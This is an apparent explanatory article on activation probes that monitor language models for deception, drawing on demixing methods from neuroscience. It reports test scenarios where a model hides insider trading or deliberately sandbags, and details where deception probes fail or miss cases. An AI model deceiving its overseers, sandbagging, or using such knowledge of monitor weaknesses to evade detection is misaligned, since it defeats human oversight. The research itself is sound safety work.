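# Separating task variables in model activations to build better internal monitors

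## What an activation monitor reads, and why variables get mixed in it

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads some of the numbers a large language model computes internally as it works. It raises an alarm when they resemble the numbers that accompany some unwanted behaviour, such as lying. Developers want such monitors partly because a model's text can look harmless when the reasoning behind it is not. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested one for this reason in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Monitors are also cheap, because the model produces its internal numbers anyway and the classifier adds very little computation. By comparison, a second language model that checks every conversation can double the computing bill, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their findings informed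 the monitors that Google DeepMind now runs in its Gemini models to catch people who seek help with cyberattacks.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes one vector (a list of numbers, typically several thousand) for each token. Each of these vectors is called an activation.

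The usual account of how activations form, the residual stream, goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector that starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Every component of the model takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention heads also draw on the vectors at earlier positions, while other components work on a single position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a prediction of the next token.

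This design alone should produce some mixing of variables. Components add their results into the same few thousand entries, and no entry is labeled with what it holds. Attention also carries information forward from earlier text, so the activation at the last word of an answer can contain traces of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation), the user's question, the character the model is playing and the word it is about to write.

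### Probes, thresholds and two ways of scoring them

A linear probe turns an activation x into a single score:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each of the d entries of x, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far x lies along it. Moving x at right angles to w does not change the score.

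Researchers find w from labelled examples, most often by logistic regression. This method maps each score s into the range from 0 to 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then adjusts w and b until the results are close to 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. A cruder method sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. Each token in an answer has its own score, and researchers commonly average these scores over the answer.

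A monitor raises an alarm when the probe's score is above a chosen threshold. The standard way to set the threshold is to run the probe on a large set of harmless conversations and pick a value that a fixed share of them, often 1%, score above. When that share is 1%, the fraction of deceptive responses that score above the threshold is called the recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

AUROC, the other common measure, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores above a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. Below 0.5, honest responses tend to score higher than deceptive ones.

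A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most positive cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by models that use software tools, a probe for falsified results reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, and only 18.9% at 1%. This happens because AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and harmless examples, most of them easy to rank, while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless examples with the highest scores. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold chosen beforehand for 5% false alarms. The paper describes that test as too small to settle much. But thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms gave false-alarm rates of 18.7 to 20.0% on the test data, so the false-alarm rate can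 also shift between the data used to set a threshold and later data.

### The deception probes of 2025

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research built their probes on Meta's open-weight chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They compared two training sets for the probes.

The first set consists of pairs of contrasting instructions, a design from earlier work by Zou and colleagues. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues later rebuilt the probe in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). They report that the set has 306 pairs and show an example with instructions they reworded. In their example, the user tells the model to provide accurate information in one half of the pair and false information in the other. The assistant gives the same true reply both times, that the world's largest mammal is the blue whale. The activations on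 the reply can therefore differ only because of what came before it. Training skips the last five tokens of each reply. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which followed the same method, the purpose is to capture the intention to be dishonest rather than falsehood in the text.

The second training set consists of short role-play scenarios. In each one, a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The model answers as that character, and the label records whether the answer was honest.

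The tests were meant to be closer to real misbehaviour. Yoo and Skapars (2026) reused them in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. In one test, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it traded on insider information. In another, it has already hidden this and must now confirm that it did not trade on insider information. In a third, the model is instructed to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on some tasks and behave normally on others. In Yoo and Skapars' copy of the data, OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the responses into honest, deceptive and ambiguous, and the ambiguous ones were dropped. That removed 218 of the 473 trading reports, so good scores on such data only show how well a monitor does on clear cases.

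Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set at 1% false positives on chat unrelated to deception, their probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. They considered this promising but still too weak for a robust defence. Other groups have replicated the result reasonably well. On the role-play scenarios, Casademunt and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.963 with a probe at layer 22. Their recall at 1% false positives was 86.7%, which they consider a match with the original, although it is below the range in the original abstract. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested the method on 31 models with a more varied collection of lies and got a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.84. With more varied training pairs, the median was 0.81.

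These probes were the starting point in 2025, and better ones now exist. By October 2026, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) had reported an AUROC of 0.987 for detecting sabotage by AI agents, using larger probes and far more training data. It is still easiest to see what goes wrong in a simple linear probe, because its output depends on only one direction in the activations.

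*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's short summary of its work, reports that GPT-4o, given only the transcript, judged whether Llama had been deceptive about as well as the best probes did. This was despite the researchers having spent more effort on tuning the probes. The deception in these scenarios was therefore mostly visible in the transcript, and the results cannot show that the probes detect anything a careful reader would miss.

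The probe also gave much lower scores to ordinary chat than to the test scenarios, and Apollo Research concluded that it may partly detect text related to deception, whether or not anyone is deceiving. The AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones in similar scenarios, but the recall figure counts false alarms only on unrelated chat, where hardly anything touches on lying. An honest trader's report could therefore score above the threshold used for the recall figure without counting as a false alarm. Judging by the AUROC, it would usually still score lower than a dishonest report, but a deployed monitor would flag any report that scored above the threshold.

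Some of the probe's mistakes are consistent with the same interpretation. For example, it flagged honest confessions of earlier deception, which are true statements about deception. The probe trained on role-play had a related weakness. It distinguished deceptive responses well from honest ones, but not from ordinary chat.

### One direction, several variables

Later tests tried to separate the variables these probes might be reading. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) cites follow-up work by Parrack and colleagues in which probes trained on instruction pairs often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt the instruction-pair probe on the same Llama model and tested whether it could separate true answers from false ones. The model gave the false answers while playing characters such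 as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and the true ones as a normal assistant. The AUROC was 0.862. When they placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

One objection to that test is that it counts a flat-earther's lines as lies because they contradict what the model says by default, while a probe for deceptive intent might reasonably treat acting differently. Another test by von Klinski and colleagues doesn't depend on how acting is classified. The model gets a simple sum and a formatting rule, such as putting the answer in square brackets, and the probe scores a correct answer that breaks the rule and a wrong answer that follows it. The AUROC was 0.170, so the probe rated the wrong answer as more honest in roughly five pairs out of six. The probe's score therefore depends a good deal on whether the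 answer follows instructions.

A toy example with two entries per activation shows how a probe can end up like this. Suppose that lying shifts the activation by (2, 1) and a fictional setting shifts it by (2, −1). In the training data, every lie occurs inside a story and every honest answer outside one. The two groups then differ by the sum of the shifts, (4, 0), and training gives w = (1, 0) if the noise is equal in both entries. The probe does well on this data because lies score 4 points higher than honest answers. But a lie outside a story and an innocent line of fiction both score 2 points above a plain honest answer, so no threshold can separate them.

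The direction w = (1, 2) could separate lying from fiction, since it gives 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 for lying and 1×2 + 2×(−1) = 0 for fiction. So the activation did hold the information, but the training data led the probe to a direction that blends it with something else. Lying moves the activation along (2, 1), which is different from the good reading direction, (1, 2). Choosing the reading direction requires knowing how fiction moves the activation as well.

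### A monkey that feels, waits and decides

Neuroscientists found the same mixing in recordings from the brain, and their vocabulary is useful here. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) reanalyses an experiment in which a monkey feels a vibration on its fingertip, waits three seconds, feels a second vibration and presses one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. The quantities that differ between recordings are called task variables. The stimulus is the frequency of the first vibration, which has six possible values; the decision is the button the monkey presses; and time is the moment within the trial. Six stimuli and two decisions make twelve conditions.

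The recordings cover 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in working memory and choice. Many of them changed their firing rate with the stimulus, the decision or both. Neuroscientists call a response to several task variables mixed selectivity. Across four datasets from monkeys and rats, Kobak and colleagues found that 65 to 90% of the signal variance came from activity that followed the course of the trial whatever the stimulus or decision, although the experiments were about differences between conditions.

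A language model offers rough counterparts:

| Task variable | In the monkey | In a language model | In the insider-trading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | frequency of the first vibration | content of the prompt, including topic and instructions | the trader's situation and the insider tip |
| Decision | button pressed | answer given | whether the report admits the tip |
| Time | moment in the trial | token position, or turn in the conversation | the first report, or the later request to confirm |

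Language models match these neural experiments only loosely. The two-second mark falls at much the same stage of every trial, while the fortieth token may fall in the middle of one answer and at the end of another. A model's decision also becomes part of its input, since later positions draw on every word it writes. In other respects, models are easier to study. The laboratories recorded their neurons over many separate sessions, whereas a researcher can save every entry of an activation at once and rerun the same prompt with one sentence changed.

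Kobak and colleagues dealt with mixed selectivity by using demixed principal component analysis (dPCA), which finds directions along which the activity varies with only one task variable. A deception monitor needs a similar direction, one whose score rises when the model deceives but does not change with the topic, the instructions or the turn in the conversation. Can methods like dPCA find such a direction in a language model, and would a monitor that uses it catch more deception in situations absent from its training data?

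## How demixed principal component analysis works

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA ignores labels, so a single component can easily vary with both the stimulus and the decision. Demixed PCA (dPCA) also summarises activity with a few directions, but it uses the labels to make the activity along each direction depend on only one task variable, as far as possible.

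An early form of dPCA dates from 2011. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues replaced it with a simpler and more flexible version in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014), and their 2016 paper gives the final account. The method averages the activity within each condition, splits the averages into parts that belong to different variables, and finds directions that recover each part from the full activity.

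### Splitting the activity into parts

In the monkey experiment, averaging gives each neuron's mean firing rate at each moment for each of the twelve combinations of stimulus and decision. These means go into a table X, with one row per neuron and one column for each moment in each combination. Subtracting each neuron's overall mean from its row gives every row a mean of zero.

The next step writes X as a sum:

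X = X_t + X_st + X_dt + X_sdt

X_t is the average of X over all stimuli and decisions at each moment, so it contains what all trials have in common. Subtracting X_t from X leaves the differences between conditions. Averaging these differences over the two decisions gives X_st, the part that depends on the stimulus. Averaging them over the six stimuli gives X_dt, the part that depends on the decision. The remainder, X_sdt, is the interaction, which depends on particular combinations of stimulus and decision. Kobak and colleagues call each part a marginalisation.

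All four labels contain a t because each part may change during the trial. Treating time, stimulus and decision alike would give eight parts: the overall mean, three separate effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. In general, M variables give 2^M parts. Kobak and colleagues expected every component to change with time, so they merged the constant effect of the stimulus with its changing effect, and did the same for the decision. Someone building a monitor might instead keep the constant part separate, because a deception score should mean the same thing at the second turn of a conversation as at the twentieth.

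The analysis of variance uses the same decomposition. When every condition has the same number of examples, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total variance, so we can attribute a percentage of the total to each variable.

### An example with four conditions

Suppose a language model plays a game in which it gives another player a true or false answer. The variable s is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and r is +1 if the other player is an ally and −1 if they are a rival. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses an activation with three entries and leaves out time. The table shows the average activation for each condition and the parts it splits into.

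| Answer | Other player | Average activation | Truth part | Role part | Interaction part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | ally | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| true | rival | (1, −1, −2) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −2) |
| false | ally | (−1, 1, −2) | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −2) |
| false | rival | (−1, −1, 2) | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

The four averages sum to zero, so there is no overall mean to subtract. The two rows with true answers average to (1, 0, 0), because their second and third entries cancel. The two rows with false answers average to (−1, 0, 0). Truth therefore changes the average activation only along the first axis. Averaging over truth gives (0, 1, 0) for allies and (0, −1, 0) for rivals, so role changes the average activation along the second axis.

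Subtracting both parts from each row leaves the interaction, which lies along the third axis and equals 2sr. It is positive when the model tells an ally the truth or lies to a rival, and negative in the other two cases. Its sign can't be predicted from the role alone or from whether the answer was true alone.

Each average activation has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, where the terms come from truth, role and the interaction, in that order. Truth therefore accounts for 1/6 of the variance, role for 1/6 and the interaction for 2/3.

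Ordinary PCA would find the interaction first because it has the most variance. Truth and role have equal variance, so PCA could then return (1, 1, 0) as easily as (1, 0, 0), even though (1, 1, 0) mixes truth and role. A score along (1, 1, 0) is highest for true answers to allies, lowest for false answers to rivals, and zero for the other two conditions. dPCA resolves this ambiguity by using the labels.

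The split also requires all four rows. If the data contained only true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, truth and role would change together, and averaging could not separate them.

### Fitting the axes

The parts are averages over many examples. A monitor receives one activation at a time and has nothing to average it with, so dPCA needs a way to estimate each part directly from the full activity. For each part φ (the Greek letter stands for any of t, st, dt and sdt), it uses two tables of weights. The decoder D_φ turns the activity into a small number of scores, and the encoder F_φ turns those scores back into activity. dPCA chooses the weights that minimise

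Σ_φ ( ‖X_φ − F_φ D_φ X‖² + λ‖D_φ‖² )

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a table. In the first term, the decoder is applied to the full activity X, but the target of the reconstruction is only the part X_φ. Because the parts are uncorrelated, this error is the sum of two others:

‖X_φ − F_φ D_φ X_φ‖² + ‖F_φ D_φ (X − X_φ)‖²

The first term measures how much of the wanted part the reconstruction misses. The second term measures how much of everything else leaks into the reconstruction, including noise if X contains individual examples. A good decoder keeps both small. The term with λ penalises large weights.

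The problem for each part can be solved separately and exactly, in three steps:

1. Regression. Find the table A that best predicts X_φ from X, without limiting the number of scores. The answer is A = X_φ Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and I is the identity matrix.
2. Rank constraint. Run ordinary PCA on the predictions AX and keep the q leading directions as the columns of a table U. This limits the result to q scores.
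3. Factorisation. Set F_φ = U and D_φ = UᵀA.

The rank constraint has no effect on a variable with two values and no dependence on time. In the example, the truth part is either (1, 0, 0) or its negative, so it already lies on one line. The constraint matters when a variable has many values or when its effect changes over time.

Capturing one variable can require several directions. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes a dPCA analysis of neural activity in monkeys that compared two patterns of vibration. Information about the first pattern occupied two nearly orthogonal subspaces, one persistent and one short-lived. A probe that read only the short-lived subspace would stop detecting the pattern while the animal still remembered it.

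### Why reading and movement need different directions

The earlier toy example shows what the two sets of axes do. In it, lying shifts the activation by (2, 1) and fiction shifts it by (2, −1). Suppose that lies and honest answers occur equally often inside and outside stories. After centring, the lying part is (1, ½) for lies and (−1, −½) for honest answers, and the fiction part is (1, −½) inside stories and (−1, ½) outside them. Without noise or a penalty, the regression step gives an encoder axis along (2, 1) and a decoder axis along (1, 2) for lying. Regression on the data therefore gives the same decoder direction that separated lying from fiction before.

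The encoder axis shows which way the activation moves when the model lies. The decoder axis has to be at right angles to the movement caused by fiction, as (1, 2) is. Using the encoder axis, (2, 1), as a probe would be a mistake here, because the lying shift scores 5 along it but the fiction shift also scores 3. In the four-condition example, the two axes coincide because the variables move the activation at right angles to one another.

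Kobak and colleagues describe a shortcut that runs PCA on each part separately, puts the resulting axes side by side in one table F, and uses the pseudo-inverse of F (the closest thing to an inverse for a table that isn't square) as the decoder. With ten axes per part, this came close to the full solution on their data. Each row of the pseudo-inverse depends on all of F, so the decoder for one variable depends on how all the others change the activity. Adding a variable to the analysis can therefore change the decoder for lying. For the same reason, a decoder that ignores fiction may still respond to any variable that nobody labelled.

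The decoder axes for different variables don't have to be orthogonal to each other, and neither do the encoder axes. In the toy example, the decoder for fiction points along (1, −2), which is not orthogonal to (1, 2). A method that required orthogonal axes could not read both variables cleanly. The 2011 version of dPCA had this requirement and used the same axes for decoding and encoding. It worked well on the vibration task, but Kobak and colleagues told their reviewers that they redesigned it after it separated variables less well on other data. On one of the monkey datasets, it found no decision components. The new version only requires the encoder axes within each variable to be orthogonal to one another, which makes the solution unique.

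Separating two variables weakens the signal when they move the activation in similar directions. A decoder of length 1 along (1, 2) picks up 80% of the length of the lying shift. If the fiction shift were (2, 0.8) instead of (2, −1), a decoder unaffected by it would pick up only about 8%, with as much noise as before. If the two shifts were parallel, no linear decoder could separate them.

Noise also makes the fitted decoder allow some leakage, because separating the variables completely would increase the reconstruction error. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to both entries of the original example moves the decoder for lying from (1, 2) to (1, 1). The lying shift then scores 3 along the decoder, and the fiction shift scores 1. As the noise grows, the decoder turns further towards (2, 1), the encoder axis. The penalty λ has the same effect, because it enters the regression formula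 in the same way as extra noise. So even with perfectly crossed data, a dPCA decoder can still respond somewhat to the variables it is meant to ignore.

The penalty is meant to prevent overfitting. When there are about as many neurons as independent data points, activity hardly varies along some directions in the training data. According to Kobak and colleagues' preprint, an unpenalised decoder can give these directions very large weights, which amplify the noise in new data. They chose λ by holding out one trial per neuron in each condition and measuring the reconstruction error. In the published analysis, the penalty made almost no difference. Kobak and colleagues think this was because they had treated the noise in each neuron as independent, and they warn that the result may not hold for neurons recorded simultaneously. A language model's activations are recorded simultaneously, so the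 penalty is likely to matter when building a monitor.

### What dPCA found in four datasets

Kobak and colleagues applied the method to existing recordings from two monkey experiments and two rat experiments.

| Animals and brain area | Task | Neurons | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, prefrontal cortex | Compare the frequencies of two vibrations | 832 | 6 frequencies × 2 decisions |
| Monkeys, prefrontal cortex | Report whether two squares appeared in the same place | 956 | 5 positions × 2 decisions |
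| Rats, orbitofrontal cortex | Go to the water port that an odour indicates | 437 | 2 odours × 2 decisions |
| Rats, orbitofrontal cortex | The same with mixtures of two odours | 214 | 4 mixtures × 2 decisions |

X_t, the part common to all conditions, made up 65 to 90% of the signal variance in these datasets. The preprint gave 70 to 90%. The dPCA components together captured almost as much variance as the same number of PCA components, so separating the variables discarded little of the activity.

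Kobak and colleagues measured separation with a demixing index, the largest share of a component's variance that comes from any one part. With four parts, the index can range from 0.25 for an even mixture to 1 for a component that depends on only one part. In the four-condition example, the direction (1, 0, 0) has an index of 1 and the direction (1, 1, 0) has an index of 0.5.

In the vibration task, the average index was 0.55 for single neurons, 0.76 for the first 15 PCA components and 0.98 for the first 15 dPCA components (0.97 in the preprint). The 2011 form of dPCA had already reached 0.95, so most of the gain over PCA came from using the labels rather than from later refinements. The index counts a component that tracks only time within the trial as perfectly demixed, although it contains nothing about the stimulus or decision. The index also uses averaged activity, so it doesn't show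 how well a component would work on a single noisy trial.

Single-trial performance was more modest. In the task with two squares, the monkey had to judge whether their positions matched. Kobak and colleagues used the leading decision components as fixed decoders and classified about 75% of trials correctly after the second square appeared, against 50% by chance. This was about as accurate as the best earlier result from a classifier built for the purpose, so demixing gave an interpretable direction with little change in accuracy.

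The 75% figure has two limitations. Most of the neurons were recorded in different sessions, so each test "trial" combined responses from many separate occasions. This removes any noise that neurons share within a trial, and shared noise can make decoding easier or harder. The test trials also came from the same conditions as the training trials, so the result doesn't show how the decoder would perform on a new kind of stimulus, as a deception monitor would have to.

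The interaction components had simple explanations. In the rat experiments, they followed reward, which Kobak and colleagues had not labelled separately because the odour and the chosen port together determine whether the rat gets water. In the task with two squares, they followed the position of the second square, which depends on the position of the first and on whether the two match. An interaction can thus be an ordinary variable that the labels determine only in combination. The third axis of the four-condition example could be one too, since a researcher who labelled each answer by whether it suited the other player's role would call that axis a main effect.

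### What near-orthogonal axes mean

Most pairs of encoder axes for different variables were nearly at right angles. Of the 277 pairs in the four datasets, 38 (14%) deviated significantly from a right angle. Since dPCA doesn't require right angles between variables, Bayones and colleagues treat such findings as support for functional separability, the idea that one neural population can carry several signals with little interference. They cite similar results from many other brain areas and tasks.

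This is a fair reply to the suspicion that the method itself produced the right angles. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. In N dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√N, about 0.035 for 832 neurons. Kobak and colleagues make this point in the preprint and conclude that the brain represents the variables independently. The finding would therefore be expected if each variable had its own arbitrary direction, even without a mechanism that keeps variables apart.

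For each component, the encoder weights formed a single hump around zero across the neurons, and a clustering algorithm found no separate groups of neurons for stimulus and decision. Demixed PCA separated the variables at the population level even though no neuron was specific to just one of them.

Nearly orthogonal axes can still interfere when one variable is much stronger than the other. Suppose that 90% of the variance lies along a single time axis and 5% along a stimulus axis, and that the cosine between them is 0.1. Reading the stimulus along its encoder axis will also pick up variation from time, about 42% as large as the variation from the stimulus. A proper decoder removes this interference. In a language model, a strong effect of token position or topic could contaminate a weak deception signal in the same way.

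### What the method needs from the data

dPCA requires discrete variables, and every combination of their values must occur. Frequency in hertz, for example, enters as six separate categories. The method makes no assumption about how activity changes from one category to the next, which lets it find irregular patterns but prevents it from filling gaps.

Unequal numbers of examples per condition are a smaller problem. Kobak and colleagues show a case with two variables and four conditions. Two entries of the activity are uncorrelated when every condition has ten examples, but when two of the conditions have a hundred instead, the correlation rises to 0.8 and the variances of the parts no longer sum to the total. They correct for this by using the condition averages and an average of the noise within conditions, so that each condition counts equally however many examples it has.

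Reweighting cannot make up for a condition that never occurs in the data. In the experiment with odour mixtures, the rats made almost no mistakes on pure odours, so Kobak and colleagues had too few wrong choices to average and had to leave pure odours out of the fit. Data from a language model that never lies to an ally would be missing a condition in the same way.

One suggested option is to fill in the missing condition's average using a simple model, such as one that adds a stimulus effect to a decision effect. This additive model assumes that stimulus and decision do not interact. If false answers to rivals were missing from the four-condition example, the model would predict an average of (−1, −1, −6) for them, whereas the true average is (−1, −1, 2). The completed table would then show no interaction, although the interaction accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the true averages.

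A complete set of conditions can also contain an unlabelled variable that always changes with a labelled one. The monkeys made few errors, and Kobak and colleagues analysed only correct trials, so the button a monkey pressed always matched which vibration was faster. The "decision" components might therefore reflect the choice, the comparison of the two vibrations or both, and dPCA cannot separate these possibilities. A deception monitor would have the same problem if every lie in its data were also a factual error.

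Kobak and colleagues needed at least about 100 neurons for satisfactory separation, and expected to need more with more than three variables. Language model activation vectors have far more entries than that, so the number of conditions limits a monitor more. Five variables with two values each make 32 conditions and 32 parts, and each condition needs enough examples for a reliable average. In their published reply to the reviewers, Kobak and colleagues say that adding variables reduces both statistical power and usefulness, so the choice of variables should depend on the scientific question.

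In the same reply, they also describe dPCA as mainly a quick way to visualise data before a more detailed analysis. Responding to a reviewer's complaint that different methods gave similar results, they concede that differences on real data are "not necessarily huge". A version of discriminant analysis fitted to the same parts gave components very similar to dPCA's on all four datasets.

The preprint also lists the reliance on trial averages as a limit, since dPCA does not specifically address how activity varies from trial to trial. Bayones and colleagues describe newer methods that address some of these limits, including model-based targeted dimensionality reduction and generalised multilinear models. These methods estimate low-dimensional activity directly as a function of the variables. They can handle single trials and continuous variables, but they assume a form for the relationship.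 dPCA is still used, for example in *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles*, to separate time, gesture and hand in recordings from the human brain.

The calculation also works on vectors from language models. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) applied it to embeddings (vectors representing a passage's meaning) of two kinds of narrative, labelled Cinderella and Routine. One set of axes captured progress through a narrative and another its kind. The researchers then kept the main time axis fixed and measured how well it separated the first and second halves of stories from a different collection, TinyStories. As a control, they repeated the test with the axis for the kind of narrative, which should contain no information about time that carries over to new stories.

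This design is closer to real monitoring than a test on held-out trials from familiar conditions, because both the stories and their source are new. It is still easier than deployment because the researchers trained a new classifier on the TinyStories scores. Only the axis had to transfer, whereas a deployed monitor must also use a threshold set beforehand. Deception by a model is also often harder to label correctly than progress through a story.

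## Regression axes, discriminant analysis and concept erasure

Unlike dPCA, regression methods assume a simple, usually linear, relationship between each variable and the activity. This assumption lets them use graded variables and work without data for every combination of values.

### One axis per variable

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, introduced a regression method called targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR). Two monkeys, A and F, watched a cloud of moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. Six levels of motion evidence, six of colour evidence, two contexts and two choices gave 144 combinations. The monkeys rarely erred when the evidence was strong, so many combinations had few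 trials.

TDR has four steps:

1. Run PCA on the condition averages and keep the first 12 components.
2. For each recorded unit and each moment, fit the firing rate as r = β₀ + β₁·choice + β₂·motion + β₃·colour + β₄·context + noise.
3. For each variable, collect the coefficients of all units into a vector, discard whatever lies outside the 12 components, and keep the vector from the moment when it is longest.
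4. Make the four vectors orthogonal, starting with choice.

Each vector from step 3 is an encoder axis, since it shows how the population moves when the variable increases by one unit. Step 4 turns some of these vectors into decoder axes. In the toy example, lying moves the activation by (2, 1) and fiction moves it by (2, −1). If fiction comes first in the order, it keeps its axis, and step 4 removes the part of (2, 1) that lies along (2, −1). This leaves (0.8, 1.6), which points along (1, 2), the direction that ignores fiction. If lying comes first, its axis remains (2, 1) and its score still rises with fiction. Only the last variable is guaranteed an axis that ignores all the others, so someone building a monitor with TDR should put the property of interest last.

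This step can also remove most of a variable's signal. In monkey F, the coefficients for colour and choice were correlated at 0.85 across units, and little of the colour signal remained after Mante and colleagues removed the part shared with choice. They could not determine how that animal processed colour information.

To check the method, they trained an artificial neural network on a similar task, where they could use the connection weights to find the true direction along which motion input entered the network. When motion was irrelevant to the task, the regression vector for motion closely matched that direction. When motion was relevant, the vector pointed mostly along the choice direction, even though the regression also included choice as a variable. This happened because the network was accumulating motion evidence into a choice, so stronger motion moved the activity further in the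 choice direction. Similarly, a regression axis for deceptive intent could pick up the answer that results from the intent.

The equation in step 2 has no interactions, but we can add the product of two variables as an extra term. In the four-condition example of truth and role, this recovers the same three axes as dPCA. Fitting the product term requires data from all four conditions. Without false answers to rivals, we can fit only the additive equation, which gives a truth axis along (1, 0, 2) instead of (1, 0, 0). Used as a probe, this axis scores a true answer to a rival at −3 and a lie to a rival at 3, so it ranks the lie as more truthful, even though the equation fits the other three conditions perfectly.

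### A signal that seemed to fade

Mante and colleagues found that the motion and colour signals were brief. After the dots appeared, activity moved along the motion or colour axis by an amount that depended on the strength of the evidence, and returned by the time the dots disappeared. The choice signal kept growing and persisted. The researchers interpreted the brief signals as momentary evidence and suggested that the sensory inputs weaken once the monkey has decided.

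Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, reanalysed the same recordings and reached a different conclusion. Their method, model-based TDR (mTDR), allows each variable several axes:

Y = x₁W₁S₁ + x₂W₂S₂ + … + x_P W_P S_P + noise

Y is a table of activity for one trial, with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment. The number x_p is the value of variable p on that trial. W_p has one column for each of the variable's axes, and S_p has one row for each axis, giving the signal's strength along it over time. A variable with one axis always moves the population's activity along the same line, but if it has two or more, the direction can change during the trial.

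Sharing a few time courses among all neurons also keeps the model small. Monkey A's data had 762 units and 15 time bins, so a separate coefficient for every unit and time bin would require 11,430 parameters per variable, compared with about 2,300 for three axes.

Aoi and colleagues chose the number of axes with the Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of free parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower values are better, so an extra axis improves the criterion only if it raises ln L by more than the number of parameters it adds. They added axes one at a time, choosing each by how much it improved the model's predictions. The model included the four variables from TDR, the absolute strengths of motion and colour, and a term for activity common to all trials. They included the absolute strengths because some neurons responded more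 strongly to evidence in one direction than in the other.

Every variable needed at least two axes, and at least three in monkey A. The motion signal first moved out along one axis, which closely resembled the TDR axis, and then rotated into other dimensions. Its projection on the first axis shrank, but the signal in the full subspace lasted for the whole stimulus.

For example, suppose that motion of strength m moves the activity by m·(cos θ, sin θ), and that θ increases from 0° to 90° during the trial. A fixed axis along (1, 0) gives a score of m at the start, m/2 at 60° and zero at 90°, although the length of the movement is always m. If the rotation continued past 90°, leftward motion would score as rightward motion. A decoder that uses both axes avoids this only if it is also given θ, which mTDR estimates through S_p.

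Mante and colleagues had tested for this possibility by estimating new axes for motion, colour and context at every moment. They judged the fixed axes adequate because the new ones explained about as much variance, with a similar time course. This result is a serious objection to the later account, because an axis refitted at each moment should follow a rotating signal.

The control measured the share of all differences between conditions at a given moment, which may explain part of the disagreement. This share can fall when the choice signal grows, even if the motion signal stays the same size. Aoi and colleagues' decoding results are more direct evidence. In monkey A, they could decode motion accurately about 150 milliseconds after the dots appeared and colour after about 200. The error then stayed low, even when the decoded feature was irrelevant to the task. A lasting choice signal cannot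 easily account for this result, because the monkey's choice did not follow the irrelevant feature.

The evidence for rotation is weaker elsewhere. Monkey F's colour signal showed no clear rotation, and neither did the signals for absolute strength. The earliest axis alone read out the choice nearly as accurately as the full set. Other work does support the idea that a code can change over time without losing information. Bayones and colleagues describe an analysis of the vibration task by Barak and colleagues, in which the population kept information about the first frequency throughout the delay while the activity pattern carrying it changed continuously.

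A signal that fades on one axis may still be present on another. If a deception probe's score drops late in a conversation, the model may have stopped deceiving, or the signal may have moved to another direction. Training a new probe on labelled activations from the later turns can help distinguish these cases. If the new probe works where the old one fails, the information is still there.

### Noise within a condition

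dPCA and the first step of TDR start from averages, whereas a monitor judges single examples, which scatter around the average for their condition. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations for deceptive and honest answers, and let Σ be the covariance of the scatter within each group: its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells record how pairs of entries vary together. For a probe with weights w, the separation between the groups is

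d′ = w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / √(wᵀΣw)

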